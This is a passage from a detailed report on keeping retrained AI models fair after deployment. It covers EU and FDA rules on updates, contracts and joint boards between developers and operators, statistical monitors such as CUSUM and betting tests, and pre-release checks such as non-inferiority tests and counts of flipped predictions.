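Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are regulated products or parts of them. The surgical model would be in the second group if it were a medical device that needed outside assessment before sale. Article 72 was not postponed, but it will have little effect until the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor come into force.

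The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly after the relevant date. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a substantial modification, which the preamble to the original Act treats as equivalent in substance to a significant design change.

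The Act doesn't settle whether retraining changes the design of a system sold before the deadline. It defines a substantial modification by comparing a change with what the original conformity assessment planned, but such a system will usually have had no assessment under the Act. A lender's supplier could sell a credit model in November 2027 and refit it every quarter with the same code and inputs. The supplier might then argue for years that the design had never changed, even if the fairness gap had doubled. A regulator could reply that the design includes how the model treats people.

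The amendments also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. European data protection law gives special protection to information such as ethnic origin, religion and health, though not to sex or age. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The new Article 4a, as published in the Official Journal, covers three more groups: deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

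A hospital may now process data on patients' ethnic origin to test a vendor's model, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The hospital must also restrict access, pseudonymise the records and document why it needed them. Article 4a expressly provides that this permission creates no obligation to test.

Two of the conditions particularly affect updated models. One is that the organisation must not let other parties receive or access the sensitive data, so the hospital can't send the company a file listing each patient's ethnic origin. It can probably send totals instead. The surgical company can calculate every fairness measure in its commitment from four numbers per group, none of which refers to an individual patient, although very small groups would still need care. The company would have to send the hospital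 its candidate model, or at least the model's scores, and let the hospital calculate the totals.

The other condition is that the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This can work for a single audit, but a model that changes every quarter must be tested each time, and a hospital that has deleted the group labels can no longer compare the next version with the last one on the same patients. The hospital could repeat the work if it still holds ethnic origin in its medical records for other lawful reasons. A lender that had collected the information only for the audit would have to collect it again.

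### Plans approved in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a device maker that wanted to retrain its model could once expect to go back for another review. The agency has since developed the *predetermined change control plan*, which lets a maker get permission for future updates in its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in final form in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. The surgical company, if its model were such a device, might fill them in like this:

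| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Refit the model every quarter on the same inputs, with no change to the cut-off |
| Method for developing, validating and releasing them | Test on the latest four quarters from all hospitals; release only if the true positive rates are within 5 points of each other and at least 75 percent in each group |
| Assessment of their impact | More flagged patients could overload the nurses; a smaller gap could come from worse results for group A; hospitals may need to return to the earlier version |

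If the FDA accepts the plan with the application, the company can make the changes the plan describes without a new submission for each one. An update that failed the test would fall outside the plan. The company therefore has a reason to put its commitment in the plan, and the regulator can object before any patient is affected.

The same arrangement could approve drift in advance. If the second entry were "release only if overall accuracy does not fall", the company's gap could grow from 4 points to 8 over four releases that all followed the plan. The FDA's reviewers might not accept so narrow a test, but the protection comes from the acceptance criteria, and a plan alone guarantees little. The criteria also need a fixed point of comparison, such as the release version, to guard against bio-creep.

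For most stand-alone high-risk systems in Europe, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to read the plan before sale. The FDA's approach is stronger in that respect but much narrower, since it covers medical devices but not systems used by lenders or welfare offices.

Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that few of the AI devices the FDA had cleared reported any retraining. For many devices, then, a frozen model growing outdated, which can cause fairness drift, has been a greater danger than a model changing too often. The count predates the final guidance, and makers may have become more willing to retrain since.

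### Updating Delta during combat

Neither set of rules applies on the battlefield, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same split appears there under far greater pressure. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors for commanders. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, describes how developers added refinements, including features for automated target recognition, to the live system while units were fighting. Updates that would once have taken months arrived in days.

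Kreps does not report that the developers retrained Delta on data from the fighting, or that an update harmed civilians. The following is an inference about how a commitment to protect civilians could fail in any system retrained this way.

Suppose a recognition model examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The old version flags 80 military vehicles and 9 civilian ones, while the updated version flags 90 military vehicles and 27 civilian ones. Developers who follow the detection rate see it improve from 80 to 90 percent. But the share of flagged vehicles that are civilian has grown from 10 to 23 percent, and soldiers who learned to trust the old version may not know that anything has changed.

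Soldiers are better placed than developers to find out what a flagged vehicle really was, though in combat they often can't. If they record a destroyed vehicle as military because the system flagged it, and the developers later train on that record, any mistake in the flag becomes part of the next version. Whatever evidence of the harm exists is held by the units, while the developers have only the code and test results.

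People need to be prepared to use even good software. Kreps recalls that in 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. With updates every few days, crews have less time to learn how the latest version behaves when the signals are unclear.

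### Arrangements that bridge the split

The law leaves much of the exchange between developers and operators open, so the two sides have to arrange it themselves. The case for the arrangements below rests more on reasoning than on measured results, and each has a weakness that one of the others can partly offset.

#### Contract clauses

A contract can attach the commitment record to the model, require the hospital to return outcomes by group, require an integrator to pass both on, and specify who pays for a repair. The AI Act already requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including the models inside it, with an exception for most free and open-source components. In the surgical case, this requirement would apply between the software firm and the company whose model it uses, but not between the software firm and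 the hospital, even though the hospital has the outcome data.

Bargaining power is the main difficulty. A small hospital that gets its models from its records supplier can't easily threaten to go elsewhere. The EU's AI Office may publish free template contract terms, which would help weaker buyers, but those terms are voluntary and cover a provider's contracts with its suppliers. A contract also protects patients only if one of its parties enforces it, and a hospital used to a product may prefer not to.

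#### Shared logs

To connect an outcome with an update, both sides need to know which model version produced each score. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted military recommendation carry a timestamp, the model version, the threshold and the supporting evidence. The same four items would also help a hospital. The hospital in the integrator example could have used them to see that the software applied a cut-off of 25 percent.

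The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short to check many commitments. The surgical company measures its gap over four quarters and then waits another 30 days to see who returns, so it needs about 13 months of logs. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but neither rule covers old versions of the model. A contract should set how long each side keeps both the logs and the old versions.

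Logs record what the model did but not what happened to the person afterwards. Someone has to link them to outcomes and demographic groups. Under Article 4a, the hospital would normally have to link them to ethnic origin itself and share only the totals.

#### Notice before an update

A notice period might have saved Relman Colfax's work on a fairer version of Upstart's credit model, or at least let the firm plan around the update. A useful notice covers what data the developer added, whether any bias correction changed, and how the candidate model performed for each group, rather than just citing "performance improvements."

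An operator may be unable to do much with advance warning of an update. If 25 patients from group B return to a hospital in a quarter, a single patient changes the group's true positive rate by 4 points, nearly the whole permitted gap. No statistical method can get a firm answer from so few cases. Long notice periods can also delay updates that repair errors now hurting people. A sensible contract would let the developer release urgent repairs at once and explain them afterwards, and would require a count of how often the developer used this exception.

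#### A right to refuse a version

Notice of an update does little for an operator that has to accept it anyway. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system that they think may be dangerous, but suspension leaves the hospital with no model. A right to refuse the update lets the hospital keep the version it has. For a hosted model, this works only if the developer agrees to keep the old version running.

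Refusing an update can also be the wrong choice, since frozen models drift too, as those in the veterans' study did. The developer may end up supporting five versions at once, and could reasonably charge for that or set an end date for support. But refusals also let the developer compare the old and new versions in live use. The comparison is imperfect, because hospitals that refuse an update probably differ from those that accept it.

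#### A joint review board

A board that includes the company, the hospitals and patient representatives can pool the hospitals' figures, hear complaints that don't fit any measure, and decide which promise comes first when two conflict. None of its members can do these things alone. Forty hospitals with 25 returning patients each from group B have 1,000 in total, so one patient changes the pooled rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

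The board's members won't be equals, however, because the company's staff will understand the model far better than the other members and will usually write the papers the board discusses. The board can correct for this by having an outside analyst rerun the main figures, if someone will pay for one. Slow decisions are harder to avoid, since a board that meets twice a year can't review every change to a model that is updated each quarter. It could approve routine releases in advance, provided they meet the written limits, and hold special meetings for any that don't. The contract would then have to require releases outside the limits to wait for the board's decision, or the company would be free to treat the board's view as advice.

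## Monitoring a model in the field

A joint board can respond to a widening gap only if someone measures it while the model is in use. In the surgical case, this requires logging every score, linking it to the patient's outcome, calculating the gap on a fixed schedule, and alerting people who have to act.

### From a score to an alert

#### Logging

The log should let someone reconstruct each decision months later. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrate a minimal one for the COMPAS reoffending scores. Each line holds a date, the type of event (a screening or a new offence), a person's ID, their group and their risk rating. A model that changes every quarter needs a little more:

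| Logged item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Patient code and discharge date | 48213, 3 March | Links the score to a later return |
| Model version | Seventh refit | Shows which update came before a change |
| Score and cut-off | 23 percent, 20 percent | Reveals a cut-off that someone has moved |
| Nurse's action | Called on 5 March | Separates the model's misses from the staff's |
| Group, held by the hospital | B | Allows a comparison |
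| Return to any hospital | 19 March | Supplies the outcome |

The log must include patients the model did not flag, because all of its misses are among them.

#### Linking outcomes to scores

Baumeister and colleagues' monitor matches a later event to an earlier score by ID, and can require the event to fall within a set time. For the surgical model, a return counts if it comes within 30 days of discharge. The hospitals should leave out patients discharged less than 30 days ago, because otherwise the latest figures will contain too many patients who came back quickly, who are probably sicker and easier for the model to flag.

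They should also report, for each group, the share of patients they followed for the full 30 days. If group B's patients more often return to a hospital outside the scheme, the records will lack many of the model's misses in that group, and the model's true positive rate for the group may look higher than it is.

#### Calculating the gap

Each hospital sends four counts per group (true and false positives, true and false negatives), separated by model version. The company adds them up and calculates the gap between groups every quarter, because it refits the model that often and a single month has too few cases. It reports each group's rate, the number of returning patients that rate is based on, and the margin of error.

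Software can check far more often. *FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that warns staff as soon as incoming records breach a fairness condition they have written. But a warning based on 12 patients is of little use, so the condition should include a minimum number of cases.

Before relying on any monitor, the company should replay old records through it, as Baumeister and colleagues did with the COMPAS data. A replay of the last three years would show how many alerts staff would have received and whether any pointed to a real problem.

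#### Responding

An alert should go to a named person at the company and a named person at each hospital, because each side can rule out causes that the other cannot. A workable set of duties, with deadlines that the contract can adjust, would be:

1. Within two working days, both sides look for faults in the data, such as a hospital whose records have stopped arriving or a cut-off that someone has changed.
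2. Within ten working days, the company scores the same patients with the release version, to find out how much of the gap came from updates.
3. Over the same period, clinicians read the records of some missed patients in the worse-off group.
4. The board decides whether the hospitals keep using the current version. The company releases no further refit until it has decided.

The last rule matters most if nobody responds to the alert, because without it the company would keep refitting the model.

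### How many cases a gap needs

A measured gap is partly chance. For true positive rates, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √( TPR_A × (1 − TPR_A) ÷ *n*_A + TPR_B × (1 − TPR_B) ÷ *n*_B )

where *n* counts only positive cases, here the patients who returned to hospital. Suppose a regional group of hospitals records 200 returning patients from group A and 40 from group B in a quarter, and the model catches 80 percent of both. The margin is about 14 points, nearly three times the 5-point gap that the company promised not to exceed.

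Most of that uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Doubling group A's positive cases to 400 would reduce the margin only to 13 points, while doubling group B's to 80 would reduce it to about 10. Reducing it to 5 points would require about 490 positive cases in each group.

Even 490 cases may not show whether the company has kept its promise. With a 5-point margin of error, a measured gap of 4 points could reflect a true gap of 9. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found the same problem in simulated outside audits, which were often inconclusive within a realistic number of queries when the gap was close to the permitted limit. Audits of true positive rates also needed more data than audits of selection rates, because true positive rates are calculated only from positive cases.

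### Pooling and delay

Pooling cases from several quarters makes the estimate more precise. Four quarters at the regional hospitals would supply 800 positive cases from group A and 160 from group B, which would halve the margin of error to about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require about 295 positive cases from group B, which would take more than seven quarters to collect.

Averaging over four quarters delays detection. If the true gap jumps from 2 to 6 points, the average is 3 points after the first quarter, then 4, 5 and 6. It exceeds the 5-point limit only after a full year, and the last patients then need another 30 days of follow-up. By then the company has refitted the model several times, so the average also mixes different versions.

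Pooling cases across hospitals avoids the delay, because the joint board's 40 hospitals together supply 1,000 positive cases from group B in one quarter. But the pooled figure can hide one hospital where the model works badly, so a hospital with an unusual population still needs its own long-run figure, even if it is rough.

### Adding up small excesses

A monitor can also keep a running total of how far the gap exceeds its limit. This is a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM:

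S(*t*) = max(0, S(*t* − 1) + gap − limit − slack)

The total starts at zero and can't go below it. The *slack* is a small allowance that keeps a gap barely over the limit from adding to the total. An alert goes out when the total passes a chosen alert level.

Suppose the limit is 10 points, the slack is 1 and the alert level is 10. A steady gap of 13 points adds 2 each period, so the total runs 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and passes the alert level in the sixth period. Larger gaps raise the alert sooner:

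| Steady gap | Added each period | First alert |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 0 | Never |
| 12 points | 1 | Period 11 |
| 13 points | 2 | Period 6 |
| 16 points | 5 | Period 3 |
| 22 points | 11 | Period 1 |

The monitor should use the signed gap, A's rate minus B's, and keep a separate total for each direction. Ignoring the sign exaggerates small gaps, as in Ceross and Zhu's calculation. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), the highest and lowest selection rates among three gender groups differed by 1.0 point in synthetic records of 5,000 people, but the gap averaged 2.4 points across random resamples of the same records. With 200 positive cases in one group and 40 in the other, a model that treated both groups identically would show an average unsigned gap of more than 5 points.

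### False alarms

An alternative is to test each period separately. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates fairness measures on each scheduled window of data and sends an alert when the window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range.

For a fair comparison, the table below assumes the same false alarm rate for both methods, an average of one in 40 periods when the true gap is exactly at an assumed limit of 10 points. The separate test raises an alert when the lower end of its 95 percent interval is above 10 points. The figures are approximate average waits for true positive rates of about 80 percent.

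| Positive cases per period | True gap | Separate tests | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 40 | 13 points | 16 periods | 11 periods |
| 200 and 40 | 20 points | 3 periods | 3 periods |
| 490 and 490 | 13 points | 5 periods | 4 periods |
| 490 and 490 | 20 points | 1 period | 1 period |

CUSUM helps most with a small, lasting excess, the kind that a series of slightly worse updates produces. It has no advantage for a sudden large jump. It also can't make up for missing data, and at the regional hospitals 11 quarters is nearly three years.

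These results require an alert level of about 26 points for the smaller groups and 6 for the larger ones. With the smaller groups, the alert level of 10 used earlier would produce a false alarm about every nine periods. An alert level copied from another organisation's monitor is therefore close to arbitrary.

Watching more groups also means more false alarms. If a company follows 20 gaps and each produces one false alarm every 40 quarters, staff will get a false alarm about every six months.

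### Two tests on simulated drift

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested a CUSUM monitor on gaps in selection rates, using simulations of 21 combinations of model and data set. The limit, slack and alert level were the same as in the first example. Each simulation began with the release of a model that had received a fairness correction, then moved the model's gap steadily back toward its uncorrected value until 60 percent of the correction's effect was lost.

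The monitor raised an alert for nine models within two steps of release, because the correction had never brought them under the limit. Five more met the limit at first and triggered an alert seven or eight steps into the shift. Seven never triggered an alert. One of these seven, a model of student performance, had a gap that rose from 1 point to about 13, but too late for the total to reach the alert level before the simulation ended.

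The early alerts are the more useful result, since a one-off audit might have recorded some of those nine models as improved. The five later alerts are weaker evidence because they all came from the same law school records. The simulation also fixed the size of every shift in advance, so the result shows how the monitor behaves but can't show how often real models drift.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a clinical monitor more severely, also on synthetic data. They generated patients for 16 diseases, three times each with different random numbers, for a total of 48 runs. The monitor compared patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, with commercially insured patients. For each window of 1,200 patients, it checked the gaps between the two groups in true and false positive rates and used the larger one. From the twentieth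 window on, the simulation suppressed correct flags for uninsured and Medicaid patients.

The researchers set the alert level at four, six or eight times the gap's normal variation during the first eight windows:

| Alert level | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
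| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

The errors behind this trade-off between speed and false alarms were not spread evenly. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of random numbers, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. In the set with most of the misses, the gap had varied a lot during the first eight windows, so the rule set a high alert level where the shift was hardest to see. A hospital that tunes its monitor on one population could therefore get different errors on the next. Roy and colleagues recommend no default setting. They advise hospitals to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, set the level on their own data, and set it again when their population changes.

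The two monitors also detect different problems. Roy and colleagues' monitor detects a rise above the model's starting gap, so a model that was unfair from the first day would raise no alert. The other monitor compares the gap with a fixed limit, which catches such a model but misses growth below the limit, such as from 1 point to 9. A company that wants both early warning of drift and proof of a breach needs both monitors. Neither study observed drift in a live system.

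### Tests that allow constant checking

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid for one look at a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Someone who keeps checking will eventually find a breach by chance. In the comparison above, separate tests have a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm in each period, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 periods is about 40 percent.

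*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this problem. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one as a game in which a sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets that the model is unfair. For the surgical model, each round could take one returning patient from each group and multiply the sceptic's money by:

1 + bet × (A's result − B's result − limit)

A result is 1 if the model flagged the patient and 0 if it missed them. With a bet of 0.1 and a limit of 5 percentage points (0.05), the money grows by 9.5 percent when the model flags only the patient from group A. It shrinks by 10.5 percent when the model flags only the patient from group B, and by 0.5 percent when the two patients' results match.

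If the true gap is 5 points or less, the sceptic can't expect to make money. By a theorem, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the game goes on and however often anyone looks. To cover gaps in either direction, the sceptic splits the stake between two games, and the alarm sounds when either has multiplied its share by 40. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5 percent. CUSUM has no such limit and will eventually raise a false alarm.

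Chugg and colleagues replayed credit, census and insurance records to compare their betting test with a standard test repeated on each new batch. The standard test raised far too many false alarms when it was not corrected for repetition, and once corrected it usually took longer than the betting test to detect an unfair model. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, as a bad update might. The betting test's false alarm rate stayed within its guaranteed limit, while the corrected standard test sometimes exceeded that limit.

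The guarantee increases the number of cases needed to confirm a violation. Suppose the true positive rates are 86 and 78 percent, as they were for the surgical model after a year. Proving that this 8-point gap exceeds the 5-point limit would take about 2,400 pairs of returning patients, even with a well-chosen bet. The 40 hospitals would need six to nine months to see that many. Halving the excess over the limit roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

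The company also has to decide whether to restart the betting test when it releases a new version. If it does, each restart brings another 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and after 14 releases the chance of at least one is above half. If it lets the test continue, bets lost while earlier versions were fair can delay the detection of an unfair one. The test may also miss a gap that opens and closes quickly. It is probably best used to confirm a breach before the board takes a costly step, with CUSUM providing an earlier, less certain warning.

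Tests that run continuously don't all offer the same protection. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) update their estimate and its margin of error after every observation. Someone who may act at any time needs a margin that holds at all times together, but some of these margins hold only at each time taken separately. Pitsiorlas and colleagues' audit also checks after every query, but they don't claim an exact false-alarm rate for it.

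### When outcomes or groups are missing

#### Late outcomes

The surgical company waits 30 days for an outcome, but a lender may wait a year to see who defaults. If the lender's monitor needs six quarters of data to raise an alert, the alert will come two and a half years after the gap opened. A lender that refits its model every quarter will have replaced it about ten times by then.

The lender can use an early sign, such as a missed payment in the first 90 days, to avoid waiting for defaults. It should first check on older loans that the gap between groups in the early sign rose and fell with the gap in defaults. If one group misses early payments more often but catches up later, the early sign will show a gap that doesn't appear in defaults.

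#### Selective labels

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, a problem known as selective labels. Its records therefore contain no applicants known to be creditworthy among those it refused, so its true positive rate (the share of creditworthy applicants it approves) always appears to be 100 percent. The lender can estimate the real rate by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, which also helps to reveal errors in the model's predictions.

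Suppose 800 approved applicants in group B repay, and the model would refuse another 1,000. The lender approves 50 of those 1,000 at random, and 20 repay. Since the lender sampled one in 20, about 400 of the 1,000 would have repaid. The estimated true positive rate is 800 ÷ 1,200, or 67 percent. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 75 percent.

Chugg and colleagues' betting test can use this kind of weighting if everyone had a known, nonzero chance of entering the data. When they tried it on records sampled unevenly by region, a milder problem than refused loans, the test took longer to detect unfairness than it did on evenly sampled records. Large weights like the lender's would slow it further.

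#### Missing group membership

Roy and colleagues note that group membership is often missing or poorly coded in real health records. A fairly small number of blanks can make it impossible to determine the gap between groups. At release, the surgical model caught 160 of 200 returning patients in group A and 76 of 100 in group B, a gap of 4 points. Suppose another 30 returning patients have no recorded group, and the model caught 15 of them. Depending on which groups those patients belong to, the model's catch rate could be anywhere from about 15 points higher in group A to about 5 points higher in group B.

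If the 15 caught patients belong to group A and the 15 missed ones to group B, group A does better by 15 points. If it is the other way round, group B does better by 5 points. Neither extreme is likely, but with blanks in 9 percent of the records, the company cannot prove that it has kept the gap within 5 points.

Estimating people's groups from names or addresses narrows the range only if the estimates are about equally accurate for the patients the model catches and those it misses. Filling in missing group data is better, for example by asking patients at their next appointment, where the law allows.

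### Small and intersecting groups

A commitment that covers sex and ethnic origin separately can miss a problem that affects only the women in one ethnic group. But dividing the data further leaves fewer cases in each group, so tiny groups distort the figures even more than they did in Simson and colleagues' evaluations. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* gives an extreme example from the COMPAS data. One model's widest gap in error rates between any two groups was 100 percentage points, the largest possible, but it fell to 30 points when groups with fewer than 30 test records were excluded. Those groups held only 8 of the 1,235 records.

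Dropping small groups makes the figures steadier but leaves the people in them unmonitored. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) keeps small groups and compares each group's selection rate with everyone else's. It uses a standard large-sample test if the group and everyone else each include at least 30 selected and 30 unselected people. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which works with any number of cases and calculates a range of plausible differences between the two rates.

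Some groups remain too small for any test. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model turns down 90 percent of all applicants, a group whose members are all turned down needs at least 35 members before the result counts as evidence of a disadvantage. In a smaller group, the same result could be due to chance.

A result of "no significant gap" may mean only that the group was too small to detect one. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, the largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was never statistically significant. The smallest group had about 30 positive cases, too few to reliably detect a gap of less than 33 points. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside every result, which takes almost no extra work and would keep readers from mistaking a lack of data for fairness.

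For the smallest groups, hospitals can pool several years of cases or combine their records with other hospitals'. They can also have clinicians read every missed case. Reading ten records can't establish a rate, but it may reveal a specific fault, such as a diagnosis that the model's inputs don't include.

### Signals that need no outcomes

Some monitoring can start the same day. Selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so the surgical company can check its second limit, on the shares of patients flagged, as soon as it has enough patients. It can also watch for missing inputs and for changes in each group's scores.

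*FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) presented an early system for monitoring a model's fairness in the field. The system ranks the scores within each group, divides them into equal-sized bands and subtracts one group's average score from the other's in each band. This method doesn't require a score cut-off or outcome data.

Ghosh and colleagues tested FairCanary on a made-up model that predicts job seekers' starting salaries. On the second day of the simulation, a data fault recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. The difference between men's and women's average predicted salaries rose from \$156 to \$8,677. FairCanary also identifies the inputs behind a change, and here it identified education. The usual measure, the difference in selection rates, missed the fault at all three salary cut-offs they tried, with the alert level set at 20 points.

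That is a good result for a data fault, which changes the scores at once. But a difference in scores doesn't mean that the model is wrong. In the surgical case, twice as many patients in group A return to hospital, so an accurate model should give that group higher scores. And if group B's patients become sicker in a way that the inputs don't capture, the model will miss more of them even though their scores stay the same. Ghosh and colleagues advise using their measure alongside measures that need outcome data.

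Developers sometimes also monitor explanations, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score. The idea is that if the model still relies on the same inputs, it probably still works as it did. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that this can be badly misleading. They added random noise to the age and race inputs of a model trained on the COMPAS data and measured false positive rates for the group they treated as protected and the one they treated as privileged:

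| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, protected group | 37.8% | 70.4% |
| False positive rate, privileged group | 10.2% | 36.2% |
| Gap | 27.7 points | 34.2 points |
| Accuracy, protected group | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy, privileged group | 68.0% | 63.6% |

The standard explanations changed little while the model became much harsher on both groups and the gap between the groups grew. Age was not among the five most important inputs before or after the change, so someone watching only that list would have seen nothing wrong.

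Zafar and colleagues propose combining explanations with other signals, including a test of whether new inputs differ from old ones and an estimate of performance based on the model's confidence. That estimate is reliable only if the model's probabilities are still accurate, and drift may have made them inaccurate. The combined system raised an alert in all 22 experiments they report, including several in which the model's performance had hardly changed. Every experiment involved drift, and they acknowledge that they still need to test for false alarms, so the alerts are no evidence that the system can distinguish harmful drift from harmless change.

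## Testing a retrained model before release

A monitor detects a bad version only after it has begun to affect people, and when the affected group is small, the alert can take years. The surgical company can look for the same harm earlier by testing its latest *candidate model*, a retrained model that no hospital uses yet.

### Six checks

| Check | What it catches that the others miss | What it can't show |
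|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference set: the same past patients at every release | A change in the model itself, since the patients stay the same | Harm to kinds of patients who have arrived since |
| Newest field data, kept out of training | A poor fit with today's patients | Harm that appears only once staff act on the scores |
| Results by group | A loss for one group behind a gain overall | People who swap places within a group |
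| Count of flipped predictions | Different decisions for many people while every rate stays the same | Whether the changes are for the better |
| Trial run on live cases, with the new scores hidden from staff | Faults in the live system, such as a missing input | How staff and patients will respond to the new scores |
| Recorded approval | Limits that someone changed after seeing the results | Harm that nobody measured |

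The first two checks work best together, when the candidate and the current version each score both sets of patients. Suppose the candidate has a gap of 4 points on the reference set and 7 on the latest quarter's patients. If the current version's gap on the latest patients is also 7, the patients have changed and the refit hasn't helped. If it is 4, the refit has widened the gap for kinds of patients missing from the reference set.

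The company would normally train on its newest records, so it has to set some of them aside for testing first. All of one patient's records should go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the company would be testing the model on patients who were already in its training data.

### What counts as a pass

A developer can test whether the data prove that a group has lost more than the permitted amount, or whether they prove that it hasn't. The two tests lead to the same decision when there are plenty of cases. When there are few, a harmful retrained model easily passes the first test, because a small sample rarely proves that a loss exceeds the limit.

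*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update lowers one group's score by 20 points when the permitted loss is 5. The sample is small, so the estimated loss has a standard error of 10 points. A developer who releases the update unless the data show that the loss exceeds the limit will release it 56 percent of the time. Requiring the data to show that the loss is within the limit, which is called a *non-inferiority test*, reduces that to less than 0.1 percent.

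Checking more groups makes the lenient rule even weaker. When developers check many groups, they usually require stronger evidence of harm in each one to avoid false alarms, which makes harm harder to prove. In one simulation with 512 cases per group, a single group lost 2.2 points, more than the 2 allowed. Under the lenient rule, the candidate passed in 93 percent of trials when one group was checked and 99.7 percent when 32 were. Under the non-inferiority test, it passed in fewer than 3 percent of trials in both cases.

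The strict rule also blocks good updates when data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits and required proof that accuracy on each digit had fallen by no more than 3 points. Candidates averaged 95.4 to 95.7 percent accuracy, compared with 94.8 percent for the current model, but failed in all five runs because 35 to 37 test images of each digit were too few to prove this. When a candidate fails, the developer keeps the current version, which is safer only if that version is not drifting.

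Scoring the same patients with both versions reduces the number of cases needed. As Ceross and Zhu explain, patients on whom the versions agree cancel out when the developer calculates the change in a group's rate. Suppose 1,000 patients from group B return to hospital and the two versions disagree about 60 of them. The estimated change in the true positive rate has a one-sided margin of error of about 1.3 points. Testing each version on a different 1,000 patients would give a margin of about 3 points, too wide to prove that a loss is under 2 points.

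### Flipped predictions

The test should also include a count, by group, of the patients on whom the released model and the candidate disagree. At release, the surgical model flagged 184 of 1,000 patients in group B and caught 76 of the 100 who returned. A candidate could drop 40 of the flagged patients, add 40 others and still match both figures, while swapping only five patients in group A. No rate in the commitment record would change, but so many swaps in one group suggest that the model has little firm basis for ranking those patients.

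Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found hidden changes of this kind in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Before training, they declared which subject each update should affect, and afterwards they counted the answers that had changed outside that subject. With medical and legal updates to their two main models, accuracy outside the declared subject moved by at most 1.3 points, but 7 to 13 percent of those answers switched between right and wrong.

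The declaration has to come first, because a developer who waits can draw the boundary around whatever changed. The surgical company might declare that a refit should mainly affect patients at hospitals that joined this year. It would then have to explain a large number of flips anywhere else. (Some flips are noise. Usama and Qadir found that merely processing chat requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of an unchanged model's replies.)

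The company can count flips on the first day because the count doesn't require outcomes. The count also sets an upper limit on the change in overall accuracy. If two versions disagree on 1 percent of cases, their error rates differ by at most 1 percentage point. Balachandran (2026) uses this fact to build a release test in *Pay Only for Disagreement*. In the experiments, 56 percent of harmless updates passed without any outcome data. When the versions disagreed too often to pass this way, the test required outcomes for only a sample of the disagreements, typically 327 cases instead of 2,906. The saving would matter most to a welfare office that has to pay an investigator to establish each outcome.

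When the outcome is rare, a low flip rate is much weaker evidence that a fairness commitment still holds. If predictions flip for ten of group B's 1,000 patients, the flip rate is only 1 percent. But if all ten return to hospital and the candidate now misses them, the group's true positive rate falls from 76 to 66 percent.

### The trial run and the record

In a trial run, often called *shadow mode*, the candidate model scores live cases but staff see only the current version's scores. A month of this would probably reveal that one hospital's software now sends blood pressure in different units, or that an integrator has changed the cut-off. A test on the reference set can't reveal either problem, because the company prepares that set itself.

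The outcomes from a trial run can mislead, because staff are still acting on the current version's scores. If a nurse's call keeps a patient well, a candidate model that would have left that patient off the list looks more accurate, even though the patient needed the call. Clinicians should therefore read the records of some patients whom the candidate would drop.

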